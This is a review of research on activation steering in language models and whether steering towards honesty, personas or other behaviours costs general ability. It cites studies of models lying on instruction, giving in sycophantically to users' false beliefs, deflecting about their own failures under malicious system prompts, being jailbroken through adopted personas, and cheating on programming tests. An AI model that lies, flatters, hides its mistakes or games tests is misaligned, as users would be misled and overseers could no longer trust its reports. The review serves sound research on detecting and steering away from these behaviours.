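Honesty is the strongest candidate for functional dependence, where an ability needs the same variable that steering changes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. On those definitions, honesty depends on an assessment of truth, and a model might use the same assessment to answer factual questions. By contrast, a model can add two numbers without representing whether a request is dangerous.

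Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. To correct the user, a model has to recall Canberra, judge the claim about Sydney to be false, and then say so. One internal signal could serve all three purposes. To find out, a researcher could remove the signal and run three tests:

- *Recall.* Ask for the capital, with no pressure to lie. If recall needs the signal, the model can no longer name Canberra, and will probably fail the other two tests as well.
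- *Judgement.* Show the model the claim about Sydney and ask whether it is true. If only judgement needs the signal, the model still names Canberra but mislabels the claim.
- *Speech.* Put the model under pressure to agree. If the signal affects only what the model says, it passes the first two tests but gives in more or less often than before.

When a model steered towards lying scores lower on an exam, the score alone can't distinguish a capability loss from the intended lying, because the model may be choosing answers that it represents as wrong.

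### Truth directions and recall

The evidence so far mostly suggests that steering can change what a model says without changing how accurately it judges statements. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, silenced 13 of the 208 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements only went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy was also nearly unchanged in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-8B it stayed at 50%, but guessing would score the same if half the statements were true, so that model had no measurable ability to lose.

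Pandey describes these heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. If the model can still judge statements without them, it must also hold that information elsewhere. The experiment tested only whether the model could judge statements it was given, not open recall.

Pandey found that the heads that matter most for sycophancy are largely the ones that matter most for distinguishing true statements from false ones, with a median overlap of 67% across twelve models. But this overlap is likely given the comparisons Pandey used. One contrasts users who are wrong with users who are right, and the other contrasts false statements with true ones, so both depend on whether a claim is true. The overlap suggests that models register falsehood in both settings, but it is little evidence about why they agree with the user anyway. When Pandey compared sycophancy with instructed lying instead,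 the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 of the top 15 heads to 6.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared cases where Llama-3.3-70B dropped its own answer to match the user's with cases where it kept its answer. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The model therefore seems to represent factual truth and giving in to a user along largely different directions, although a classifier trained on every kind of example together found a direction that worked for all of them.

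They also steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average. The general truth direction lowered them by about 7%, and the sycophancy direction lowered them further. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct one unchanged, which looks more like better judgement than better recall.

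*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's ability to recall facts and its ability to judge truth could be separate at first and connected later. The researchers trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorised facts within a few steps, but only much later developed a signal that separated true statements from false ones. It therefore didn't need this truth signal for recall. Once learned, the signal improved the network's predictions, because one false statement in the text makes another more likely. If large models learn in the same way, steering the truth signal could change which facts a model states without erasing any of them.

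If factual accuracy depends on truth directions, disturbing them should also lower exam scores more in history than in mathematics. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that these directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and become unreliable when the truth of a statement depends on intermediate results.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, come closest to testing recall itself. They told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts that it almost always gets right. Silencing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of its honest mistakes, so it could still recall the facts. However, they chose the heads by how well silencing them restored correct answers, which would exclude any head that recall needs. The experiment shows that lying can be switched off without losing these facts, but not that lying and recall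 generally use different heads.

They then steered the same model and measured its MMLU accuracy:

| Steering | Strength | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Towards lying | 0.5 | 57.1% |
| None | 0 | 61.3% |
| Towards honesty | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Towards honesty | 1.0 | 59.7% |

At the higher strength, the share of honest answers to prompts that told the model to lie rose from 20% to 60%, yet the MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points. The score fell further when the model was steered toward lying, but some of that drop may come from deliberate wrong answers. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying shares neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking, but MMLU is a poor test of either.

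### Three ways to push towards honesty

A much larger loss appears in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which tested steering as a defence against malicious system prompts. In the honesty experiments, the system prompt gives the model a role, describes a failure it has committed, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish activations from honest and evasive answers. The classifier provides both the steering direction and a boundary between the two groups. They built a compassion direction in the same way, from compassionate and dismissive replies to distressed users.

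They compared three methods. Let r be an activation's reading along the direction and m the boundary.

- *Fixed addition* adds the same vector to every token. Its length is α times the gap between the average honest and evasive readings.
- *The target method* leaves a token alone if r is above m. Otherwise, it sets the reading to the honest average plus α standard deviations.
- *The mirror method* also acts only below m, but changes the reading to r + 2α(m − r), so tokens near the boundary barely move.

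For honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers chose α = 4 for fixed addition, 36 for the target method and 4 for the mirror method. If evasive answers average 0, honest answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is 5, the new readings are:

| Original reading | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| 3 | 43 | 46 | 19 |
| 4 | 44 | 46 | 12 |
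| 6 | 46 | 6 | 6 |

All three methods steer a typical evasive token about equally strongly. They differ on tokens near the boundary, which matters if the boundary is misplaced.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades conversations on 80 questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with those of the unsteered model, and a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse. The trait scores below run from 0 to 100. Under the malicious prompts, the unsteered model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion.

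| Steering | Method | Trait | MMLU | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 82.2% | Baseline | 50% |
| Honesty | Fixed addition | 75 | About 69% | Lower | Lower |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 65.8% | Lower | Lower |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | Near baseline | Near baseline |
| Compassion | Fixed addition | 78 | About 75% | Lower | Lower |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 78.3% | Near baseline | Near baseline |
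| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 82.1% | Near baseline | Near baseline |

With the target method, honesty steering lowered MMLU scores by about 16 points, but compassion steering lowered them by only 4. At first sight, this fits functional dependence, since factual knowledge should depend more on a representation of truth than on one of compassion.

### A misplaced boundary

The researchers instead blame the honesty boundary. In Llama, tokens from neutral text, including MMLU questions, fall around or below it. The target method therefore treats these questions like evasive answers and pushes them far past the honest average. The figure of 36 standard deviations somewhat overstates the push, because the standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens.

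Most of the evidence supports this diagnosis. The mirror method uses the same direction and boundary but moves tokens near the boundary much less, and it lost only about 3 points of MMLU. Part of this advantage comes from weaker steering, since the mirror method restored less honesty. On *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, it raised honesty from 53.6% to 75.5%, compared with 81.2% for the target method. The mirror method still achieved about 80% of the target method's gain with a fifth of the MMLU loss.

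The loss also disappeared in another model, Qwen3.6-27B, where the target method raised the honesty score from 31 to 66 while MMLU stayed within 0.6 points of its normal score.

Comparing the three methods also gives a rough test of whether exam answers functionally depend on the information along the direction, because each method treats that information differently. Fixed addition keeps the differences between readings. The target method erases them for every token below the boundary, and the mirror method reverses their order, so that in the example 3 ends up above 4. If exam answers depended on those differences, fixed addition should have done the least harm. Instead, it lowered exam scores by 13 points, nearly as much as the target method did. The losses track how far each method moved neutral text rather than what it did to the differences between readings.

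The 16-point loss comes mainly from faulty calibration. The misplaced boundary explains why the method steered neutral text, but not why the steering did so much damage. Steering by the same amount along random directions would show whether the honesty direction is unusually harmful. Compassion steering isn't a matched control because it used a lower strength and a different boundary.

These results also don't rule out functional dependence on some other truth signal. The researchers built their direction from scenarios in which the system prompt had already stated the facts, so the model never had to recall them from training. The position of neutral text also suggests that the direction may represent admitting to something rather than truth in general, since a general truth direction should presumably give an ordinary factual passage a high reading.

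### Inference-Time Intervention

An earlier paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), reported the opposite result, that steering towards truth raised exam scores. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the best classifiers, typically 48 heads, towards the average for true answers.

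TruthfulQA scores free-text answers for truthfulness and informativeness, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "I have no comment". The main score is the product of the two. Steering the chat model Vicuna raised truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6% and the product from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the product by truthfulness gives informativeness, which fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering made LLaMA-7B decline to comment more often, and beyond some strength the product fell.

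Li and colleagues then applied the directions unchanged to other tests. LLaMA-7B's MMLU accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, which they think is probably because MMLU and TruthfulQA have similar question formats. They found that random directions barely changed TruthfulQA scores, but they don't report how those directions affected MMLU scores. The gain still shows that steering towards truth needn't reduce exam performance. However, steering doubled Vicuna's perplexity on web text.

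They took their results as a sign that models represent more true information internally than they express. Their best single-head classifier was right 83% of the time, and they reported a gap of 40 percentage points between classifier accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. But the classifier only has to label an answer true or false, which guessing gets right 50% of the time, while the model has to write an answer to a question designed to mislead. That difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) includes the answer "Mostly Not" in its full title.

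Later work gives better evidence that such directions have a specific effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction and measured a difference of 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering strength, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth directions switched almost all of the models' true-or-false labels for statements, except in Qwen. This result shows that steering can control judgements, or at least labels, but it doesn't test recall.

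### What moves a TruthfulQA score

TruthfulQA is a poor way to tell whether honesty steering changes a model's knowledge. A model that usually repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis can score higher after steering because it has better access to the medical facts (a change in knowledge), because it stops repeating a claim it already represents as false (a change in honesty), or because it declines to answer (a change in caution).

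A model's caution can change without a change in its factual knowledge. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) adapted 100 TruthfulQA questions so that the right response was to abstain. GPT-4o answered all of them by default and none after an instruction that added no facts but told it to abstain when it lacked evidence.

Scoring answers for informativeness can reveal that a model never commits to an answer, but it misses some changes in style. When Li and colleagues steered Alpaca, another chat model, truthful answers rose from 33% to 67%, and nearly all remained informative. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the same questions rose only from 28% to 32%. If Alpaca had gained much better access to the facts, its multiple-choice score should have risen further. A new tendency to contradict popular claims could explain the difference, just as losing that tendency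 could explain why TruthfulQA scores fell when Arditi and colleagues removed refusal.

Steering can make a model more stubborn, whether or not it is right, without changing its accuracy score. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to keep its answer when a user objects. The model stopped abandoning correct answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but it also corrected wrong ones only 1.5% of the time, down from 13.8%. Overall accuracy stayed the same.

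MASK avoids part of this problem by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer without pressure, so ignorance doesn't count as dishonesty. Honesty and factuality scores can diverge widely. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models in Dutch, gave GPT-5 the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score of the models tested.

Training experiments also suggest that a model's willingness to admit ignorance can change while its abilities stay intact. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that began inventing answers after training on a question-answering dataset, and largely recovered after 60 more steps of honesty training. *TruthRL* (2025) rewarded correct answers and neither rewarded nor penalised abstaining, which reduced invented answers while preserving accuracy on GSM8K. Rewarding abstention made the model abstain too often.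 GSM8K tests arithmetic rather than recall, so a stricter test would be to remove an honesty direction and then ask SimpleQA questions with no pressure to lie.

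## Persona steering and general ability

A model may need to assess truth to answer an exam question, but it has no obvious need to be extraverted or kind. If steering such traits lowers exam scores, it is unlikely to be because the model needs them to answer. The steered trait may still conflict with the task. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) notes that steering a model towards low openness can make it refuse to interact, which a benchmark would count as a wrong answer.

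### Steering during training and after it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measured how steering evil, sycophancy and hallucination affects MMLU scores. Each vector was a difference of means between responses in which they told a model to show the trait and responses in which they told it to avoid the trait. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on data that strengthened these traits, and tried two ways of countering the change:

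- *Run-time steering* subtracts the vector while the fine-tuned model writes.
- *Preventative steering* adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

Adding an evil vector during training is meant to prevent the model from becoming evil. The vector already supplies the trait, so training should change the weights less to produce it. When the vector is removed after training, the trait should be weaker.

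MMLU accuracy fell as run-time steering grew stronger, a result that *Open Character Training* (2025) also cites. The paper that reported this drop claims only that preventative steering preserves ability better than run-time steering does. Its announcement went further, describing "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores.

One reader disputed this, citing the plotted results for evil. By that reader's estimate, preventative steering at a strength of 1.0 lowers the evil score from about 90 to 50, but also lowers MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. The model would then lose about a quarter of its margin over guessing and keep more than half of the trait. This is also a fairly weak setting, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the original work's range of strengths as 1 to 5. Estimates read off a plot are rough, but an error of a point or two would not explain an eight-point fall. If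 the estimates are right, the paper's comparative claim can still hold, but the announcement's claim is too strong for this case.

One of the authors later reported a preliminary test that used correct medical advice as the training data and the evil vector at a strength of 3.0.

| Model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuned with steering | 72.3% |

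Both fine-tuned versions made medical mistakes 4% of the time, down from 12%, so steering didn't stop the model from learning. The loss of general ability without steering probably came from training on narrow data, which is how *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains similar changes in its models. Steering seems to have prevented that loss, although some of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

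The test doesn't address the reader's objection, because training a model on correct medical advice doesn't make it evil. The disputed loss appeared when the training data and the vector both pushed the model towards the trait. To settle the dispute, researchers would need MMLU scores from models trained on data that promotes the trait, with and without steering, at several steering strengths.

Both sides' figures are weak evidence about entanglement, because a preventatively steered model is tested without the vector, so its score reflects what training did to the weights. Even an eight-point loss might mean only that the weights had adapted to the vector during training and worked less well without it. The run-time results are more relevant, and they did show a loss. To link that loss to evil in particular, a researcher would have to compare it with the loss from equally long vectors for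 unrelated traits.

*Open Character Training* trained three personas into the weights of three models, without steering, and tested them on five benchmarks. The loving and flourishing personas reduced scores slightly or not at all. Only the misaligned persona reduced them notably, which the paper attributes to traits that explicitly mention intelligence or instruction following. A model can therefore become more loving and keep its abilities, so if run-time steering towards the same trait lowered its scores, the cause would probably be the steering method rather than the trait.

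### Constant pushes along five traits

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered models along the Big Five personality traits. Without steering, Llama-3-8B scored 69.3% on MMLU and 84.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives the change in percentage points when they steered it towards or away from each trait at a strength of 4.

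| Trait | MMLU, towards | MMLU, away | ARC, towards | ARC, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2 | −6 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.8 | −0.9 | −4 | 0 |
| Extraversion | −1.8 | −0.9 | −6 | −2 |
| Agreeableness | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | −1.8 | 0.0 | +2 | −4 |

The average change is −0.9 points on MMLU and −2.2 on ARC. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that steering preserves reasoning and knowledge, but their tests are too small to rule out a loss of several points. Most MMLU scores differ by multiples of about 0.46 points, which suggests a test of around 218 questions, so the largest fall is about five questions. They report using 500 questions for ARC, but every score is an even whole number, which is very unlikely with 500 questions and certain with 50. If they used 50, a six-point fall is three questions.

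The steering was also fairly weak. The experiments used the highest strength that kept fluency above 3.5 out of 5. These strengths ranged from 4 to 12, and the exam results come from the bottom of that range.

*Persona Matters* (2026) reports larger losses in models steered as they wrote short answers to questions, which another model graded. Steering towards the traits changed the normalised score by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. The larger model's scores may have changed less because it is more robust, or because the same steering setting was weaker relative to its activations. In the smaller model, steering towards the opposite of each of the seven traits lowered quality, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful directions. Being factual should help a model answer questions, so disruption from the steering itself is a more plausible cause than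 a conflict between trait and task. Such a conflict might explain why humorous and emotional styles lowered exam accuracy in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment.

Raj also tried a stricter limit than three points, requiring the exam loss to stay within one point even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. Under this limit, the best strength was zero in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Some of the rejected pushes may have been harmless, because a push could also fail if the test was too noisy to rule out a larger loss.

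### Keeping a model within its usual range

Another steering method acts only when the model strays from its normal character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles it fully adopted from its average activation when answering as itself. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points towards the helpful character that chat models adopt by default.

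Models stayed close to the Assistant character when users asked for help with coding or editing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotions or asked about the model's own consciousness. After moving away in one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading along the axis, a method they call activation capping. With v as the axis scaled to length one and τ as the minimum, the edit is

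h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v)v

If the reading h · v is below τ, the edit raises it to exactly τ. Otherwise, nothing changes. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the readings in their role-playing data, which is close to the average reading for the Assistant's own responses. They applied the limit to every token, in 8 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

They tested abilities on four benchmarks:

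| Benchmark | Ability | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected the limit might weaken softer skills. They also ran 1,100 attacks that told the model to adopt a persona likely to help with a harmful request. Without the limit, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on the benchmarks.

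Some settings improved scores slightly. Staying in the Assistant's character could help a model follow instructions, but small gains could also be due to chance. A score of 90% on 1,000 arithmetic problems has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, so a few would probably beat the unsteered model by luck. They also chose their final setting for its balance of safety and benchmark performance, which made it less likely to show a drop in scores.

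### Why a limit is a weaker test than a push

Suppose the minimum reading is 20, and compare the limit with a constant push of 15 units towards the Assistant.

| Text | Original reading | Change from limit | Change from push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answer | 24 | 0 | 15 |
| Science answer | 21 | 0 | 15 |
| Emotional conversation | 18 | 2 | 15 |
| Playing a villain | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Suppose that arithmetic overlaps heavily with the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.5. The constant push shifts the activation by 7.5 units along the arithmetic direction, which could well make the answer wrong. The limit doesn't change the answer, so the score stays the same. But the score under the limit would also stay the same if arithmetic and the axis had nothing in common, so we can't use it to tell whether they overlap.

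When the limit does act, it moves the activation to a value that is normal for the Assistant. This avoids much of the damage that unfamiliar activations cause, which is good for users but makes the test even milder.

How mild the test was depends on how often the limit changed activations during the benchmarks. A threshold near the Assistant's average could slightly change the activations on many ordinary tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared the threshold with Qwen3-32B's average activations when it answered as itself in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the threshold, so the limit would leave it unchanged. If activations were similar during the English benchmarks, the limit did little there.

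The same result suggests a harder test, GSM8K in Swahili. The averages for the other 30 languages were below the threshold, generally furthest below for languages with little training text, so the English limit would apply even during ordinary arithmetic. A loss would need careful interpretation, because the Swahili version of the axis has a cosine of only 0.38 with the English one, compared with 0.97 for two separate English extractions. Part of the push would therefore be along something other than the Swahili Assistant. Fiction in English would avoid this mismatch, and requests for a particular authorial voice also move the model away from the Assistant.

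*PERSONA* (2026) reports that MMLU scores held steady or improved slightly under its method, which sets the steering strength for each prompt. It also reports that the method chose strengths near zero on MMLU questions, so the scores are similarly weak evidence about whether steering affects general ability.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared a limit with a constant push along one direction. They targeted cheating on programming tests rather than a personality trait. Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B cheated on 27% of impossible tasks and solved 75% of ordinary ones. It solved 72% or 73% of ordinary tasks under limits strict enough to stop the cheating, and 70% or 77% under constant pushes that stopped it. With 60 attempts per setting, these differences could all be due to chance.

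Meek and colleagues prefer limits partly because each edit risks a side effect, and limits edit fewer tokens. Their constant pushes are better evidence than the limits that the direction is separate from coding ability, because they altered every token of the model's reasoning and caused no clear loss. However, the test could have missed a loss of several points.

### Traits that interfere at right angles

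Steering one personality trait usually changes others. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether overlap between the traits' steering directions causes this. They adjusted the Big Five directions of two 8-billion-parameter models in several ways. The strictest adjustment made all five directions exactly orthogonal and, in Llama, kept 83% to 94% of each original direction's signal.

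A judge model then scored the steered text for all five traits from 1 to 5. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as the difference between steering towards a trait and steering away from it.

| Steered trait | Change in that trait, original | Largest other change, original | Change in that trait, orthogonal | Largest other change, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
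| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The largest unintended change averaged 3.1 points with the original directions and 2.9 with the orthogonal ones, still nearly as large as the intended change. Overlap between these five directions therefore explains little of the interference.

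This evidence best supports shared later computation among the four senses of entanglement, meaning that later layers combine directions that are separate where the researcher steers. Steering towards openness raised extraversion by 3.0 points, but steering towards extraversion raised openness by only 1.9, a difference that overlap alone can't explain.

Two other explanations remain. Many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, as Luo and colleagues found for sycophancy, so an openness vector at right angles to one agreeableness vector may still overlap with another. The judge may also be responding to the text as a whole. A warm, curious reply can seem open, agreeable, extraverted and calm at once, even if the model represents those qualities separately. Having the judge score writing by people with known personality scores would show how much it conflates the traits.

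Other work also finds that the overlap between steering vectors poorly predicts how much steering one behaviour affects others. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that removing the overlap between trait vectors barely changes behaviour. Its Big Five vectors were already nearly orthogonal, unlike those of Bhandari and colleagues, so the amount of overlap seems to depend on how researchers build the vectors. Raj measured 1,176 effects of steering one behaviour on another. Directions that pointed the same way tended to shift behaviours the same way, but the size of the overlap barely correlated with the size of the effect (rank correlation 0.04).

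These results concern interference between traits, and applying them to abilities requires a further inference. Bhandari and colleagues measured fluency but did not run exams. Fluency fell with the adjusted vectors. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when they steered towards the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when they steered away. They suggest that making the directions orthogonal removes shared components that fluent writing needs. However, they took the earlier fluency scores from their previous paper, so some of the difference may come from comparing separate experiments.

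The interference may also be avoidable. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds each new trait's direction in activations already steered for the earlier traits. This method set several traits at once more reliably than adding directions found separately, and it produced stronger personalities at the same perplexity. Even if later layers combine the traits, a developer may still be able to find directions that account for how those layers combine them.

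## Unintended changes in tone, content and safety

Behaviours other than personality traits also interfere with one another. Ong and colleagues steered models towards dozens of behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to writing unit tests, and measured how each one changed the others. Their results show how often steering has side effects while the text stays fluent, and how well the angles between steering directions predict those effects. The study included no capability tests, so it can't show directly whether a behaviour shares representations with an ability.

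### A matrix of 67 behaviours

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and did this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered only with directions that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models respectively. They measured all 67 behaviours as possible side effects.

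A behaviour can only appear if the prompt allows for it. A question about tardigrades, for example, doesn't show how a model would treat an angry customer. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, emotional messages, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For every direction and prompt, the model wrote four answers at each of five strengths, which ranged from steering away from the behaviour to steering towards it by the same amount. A judge model then scored each answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

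The line they fitted to each prompt's scores has this slope:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s ÷ Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is an answer's score, α is the signed strength that produced it, and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores are 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. The slope is 0.12 per unit of strength, or a change of 0.48 points over the whole range. Averaging the slopes over all 96 prompts gives one entry in a "cross-effect matrix", where each row is a steered behaviour and each column is a measured one. A straight line is a reasonable summary, because allowing it to curve typically explained only another 6% to 8% of the variation.

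The steering strengths stayed below the point where the text degenerated. In the two Gemma models, the largest pushes were between about 1% and 10% of the average activation's length. Rescaling after a push that small leaves more than 99% of every other component, so crowding out of those components can't explain the side effects in these models. In Qwen, the largest pushes were between 30% and 80% of the average length, which is enough to shrink the other components by up to about a fifth.

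### How much else changed

Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. Some side effects were much larger than the median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request raised its initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

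Steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered only six entries of the matrix and used a single random seed. It also does not show whether the side effects come from the target behaviour itself or from something else encoded in its vector.

The measurements are repeatable. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. It is less certain that the scores measure what they are labelled as measuring. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's own standard for agreement on only four. Agreement was nearly perfect for empathy and detecting harmful intent, but the lowest correlation was 0.30.

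### From terse to elaborate

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. At one end of the scale, answers are short and punchy and contain only what the user asked for, while at the other they include examples, background and unrequested suggestions. A steering direction that moves a model along this scale changes many of the 67 scores at once, so hundreds of side effects may reflect one underlying change.

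The pattern could be an artefact of the judge, if the judge simply gives longer answers higher scores for thoroughness, initiative and many other behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested this on unsteered text, where the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The judge therefore doesn't normally score the behaviours as one. After they adjusted the scores for answer length, the main pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the remaining variance. So steering seems to change how much the model elaborates, and the judge's scores seem to reflect the resulting content.

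For roughly half of the significant side effects, most of the change lies outside the pattern, and at least 80% keep the same sign once the pattern is removed. How strictly a model refuses requests follows the pattern closely in Qwen but much less so in the Gemma models. A developer who makes Qwen more concise may therefore also change how it refuses, which might not happen with the same edit in Gemma.

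Some behaviours also change under almost any steering. Which behaviour is measured explains, on its own, 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, compared with 5% to 15% for which behaviour is steered. A rise in initiative when a researcher steers towards empathy is therefore weak evidence that the two are linked, unless initiative rises more than it does when steering in other directions.

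### When A raises B but B lowers A

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness raised disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure lowered thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Ong and colleagues retested these opposite-sign pairs by requiring both effects to be significant in their observed directions. All 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B met this requirement, as did 89 of the 90 they could test in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

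Side effects with opposite signs are more informative than side effects that differ only in size. If initiative is easier to shift than empathy, steering empathy will affect initiative more than steering initiative affects empathy, even if the link between them is the same in both directions. But a difference in sensitivity can't turn an increase into a decrease, so it can't explain opposite signs.

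Symmetric measures of similarity, such as the cosine, also can't predict these asymmetric effects. Suppose steering towards A raises B by 0.3, and steering towards B lowers A by 0.3. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both effects. The prediction with the smallest squared error is zero, which is the same as predicting no side effect.

When Ong and colleagues tried to predict the effects of held-out behaviours, the plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of five symmetric measures reached 23%, but the best measure differed between models, so a researcher would need the matrix to choose one.

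The ceiling is probably so low because the cosine contains no information about how easily steering changes each behaviour or how later layers use the direction. Asymmetry can't be the main reason. The differences between the two effects in each pair account for about 35% to 41% of the matrix's total squared size, so a perfect symmetric measure could still capture around 60%. This estimate is rough because the total includes each behaviour's effect on itself.

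One common safety check predicts changes in refusal especially poorly. Before using a steering vector, a developer may compute its cosine with the refusal direction and treat a value near zero as a sign that the model will still refuse harmful requests. Across the steered behaviours, this cosine had a correlation of −0.22 to −0.11 with the measured effect on refusal. The uncertainty range includes zero but excludes the clear positive correlation that the check depends on.

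### Forecasting a side effect

The direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction that later layers read. Suppose a researcher steers towards thoroughness along (1, 0) and towards disclosing uncertainty along (0, 1). These directions are orthogonal, so their cosine is zero. Now suppose later layers read uncertainty along (0.3, 1) and thoroughness along (1, −0.3). The side effects are then

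thoroughness on uncertainty: (1, 0) · (0.3, 1) = 0.3

uncertainty on thoroughness: (0, 1) · (1, −0.3) = −0.3

Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects without steering the model. First, they trained a linear probe for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the point of steering. Next, they fitted a linear map, W, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer. Both came from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The forecast for steering towards behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

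forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction and rⱼ is the probe. The map carries the direction forward, and the probe reads what arrives.

The table compares this rule with simpler ones. Each value is the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a held-out behaviour.

| Prediction from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
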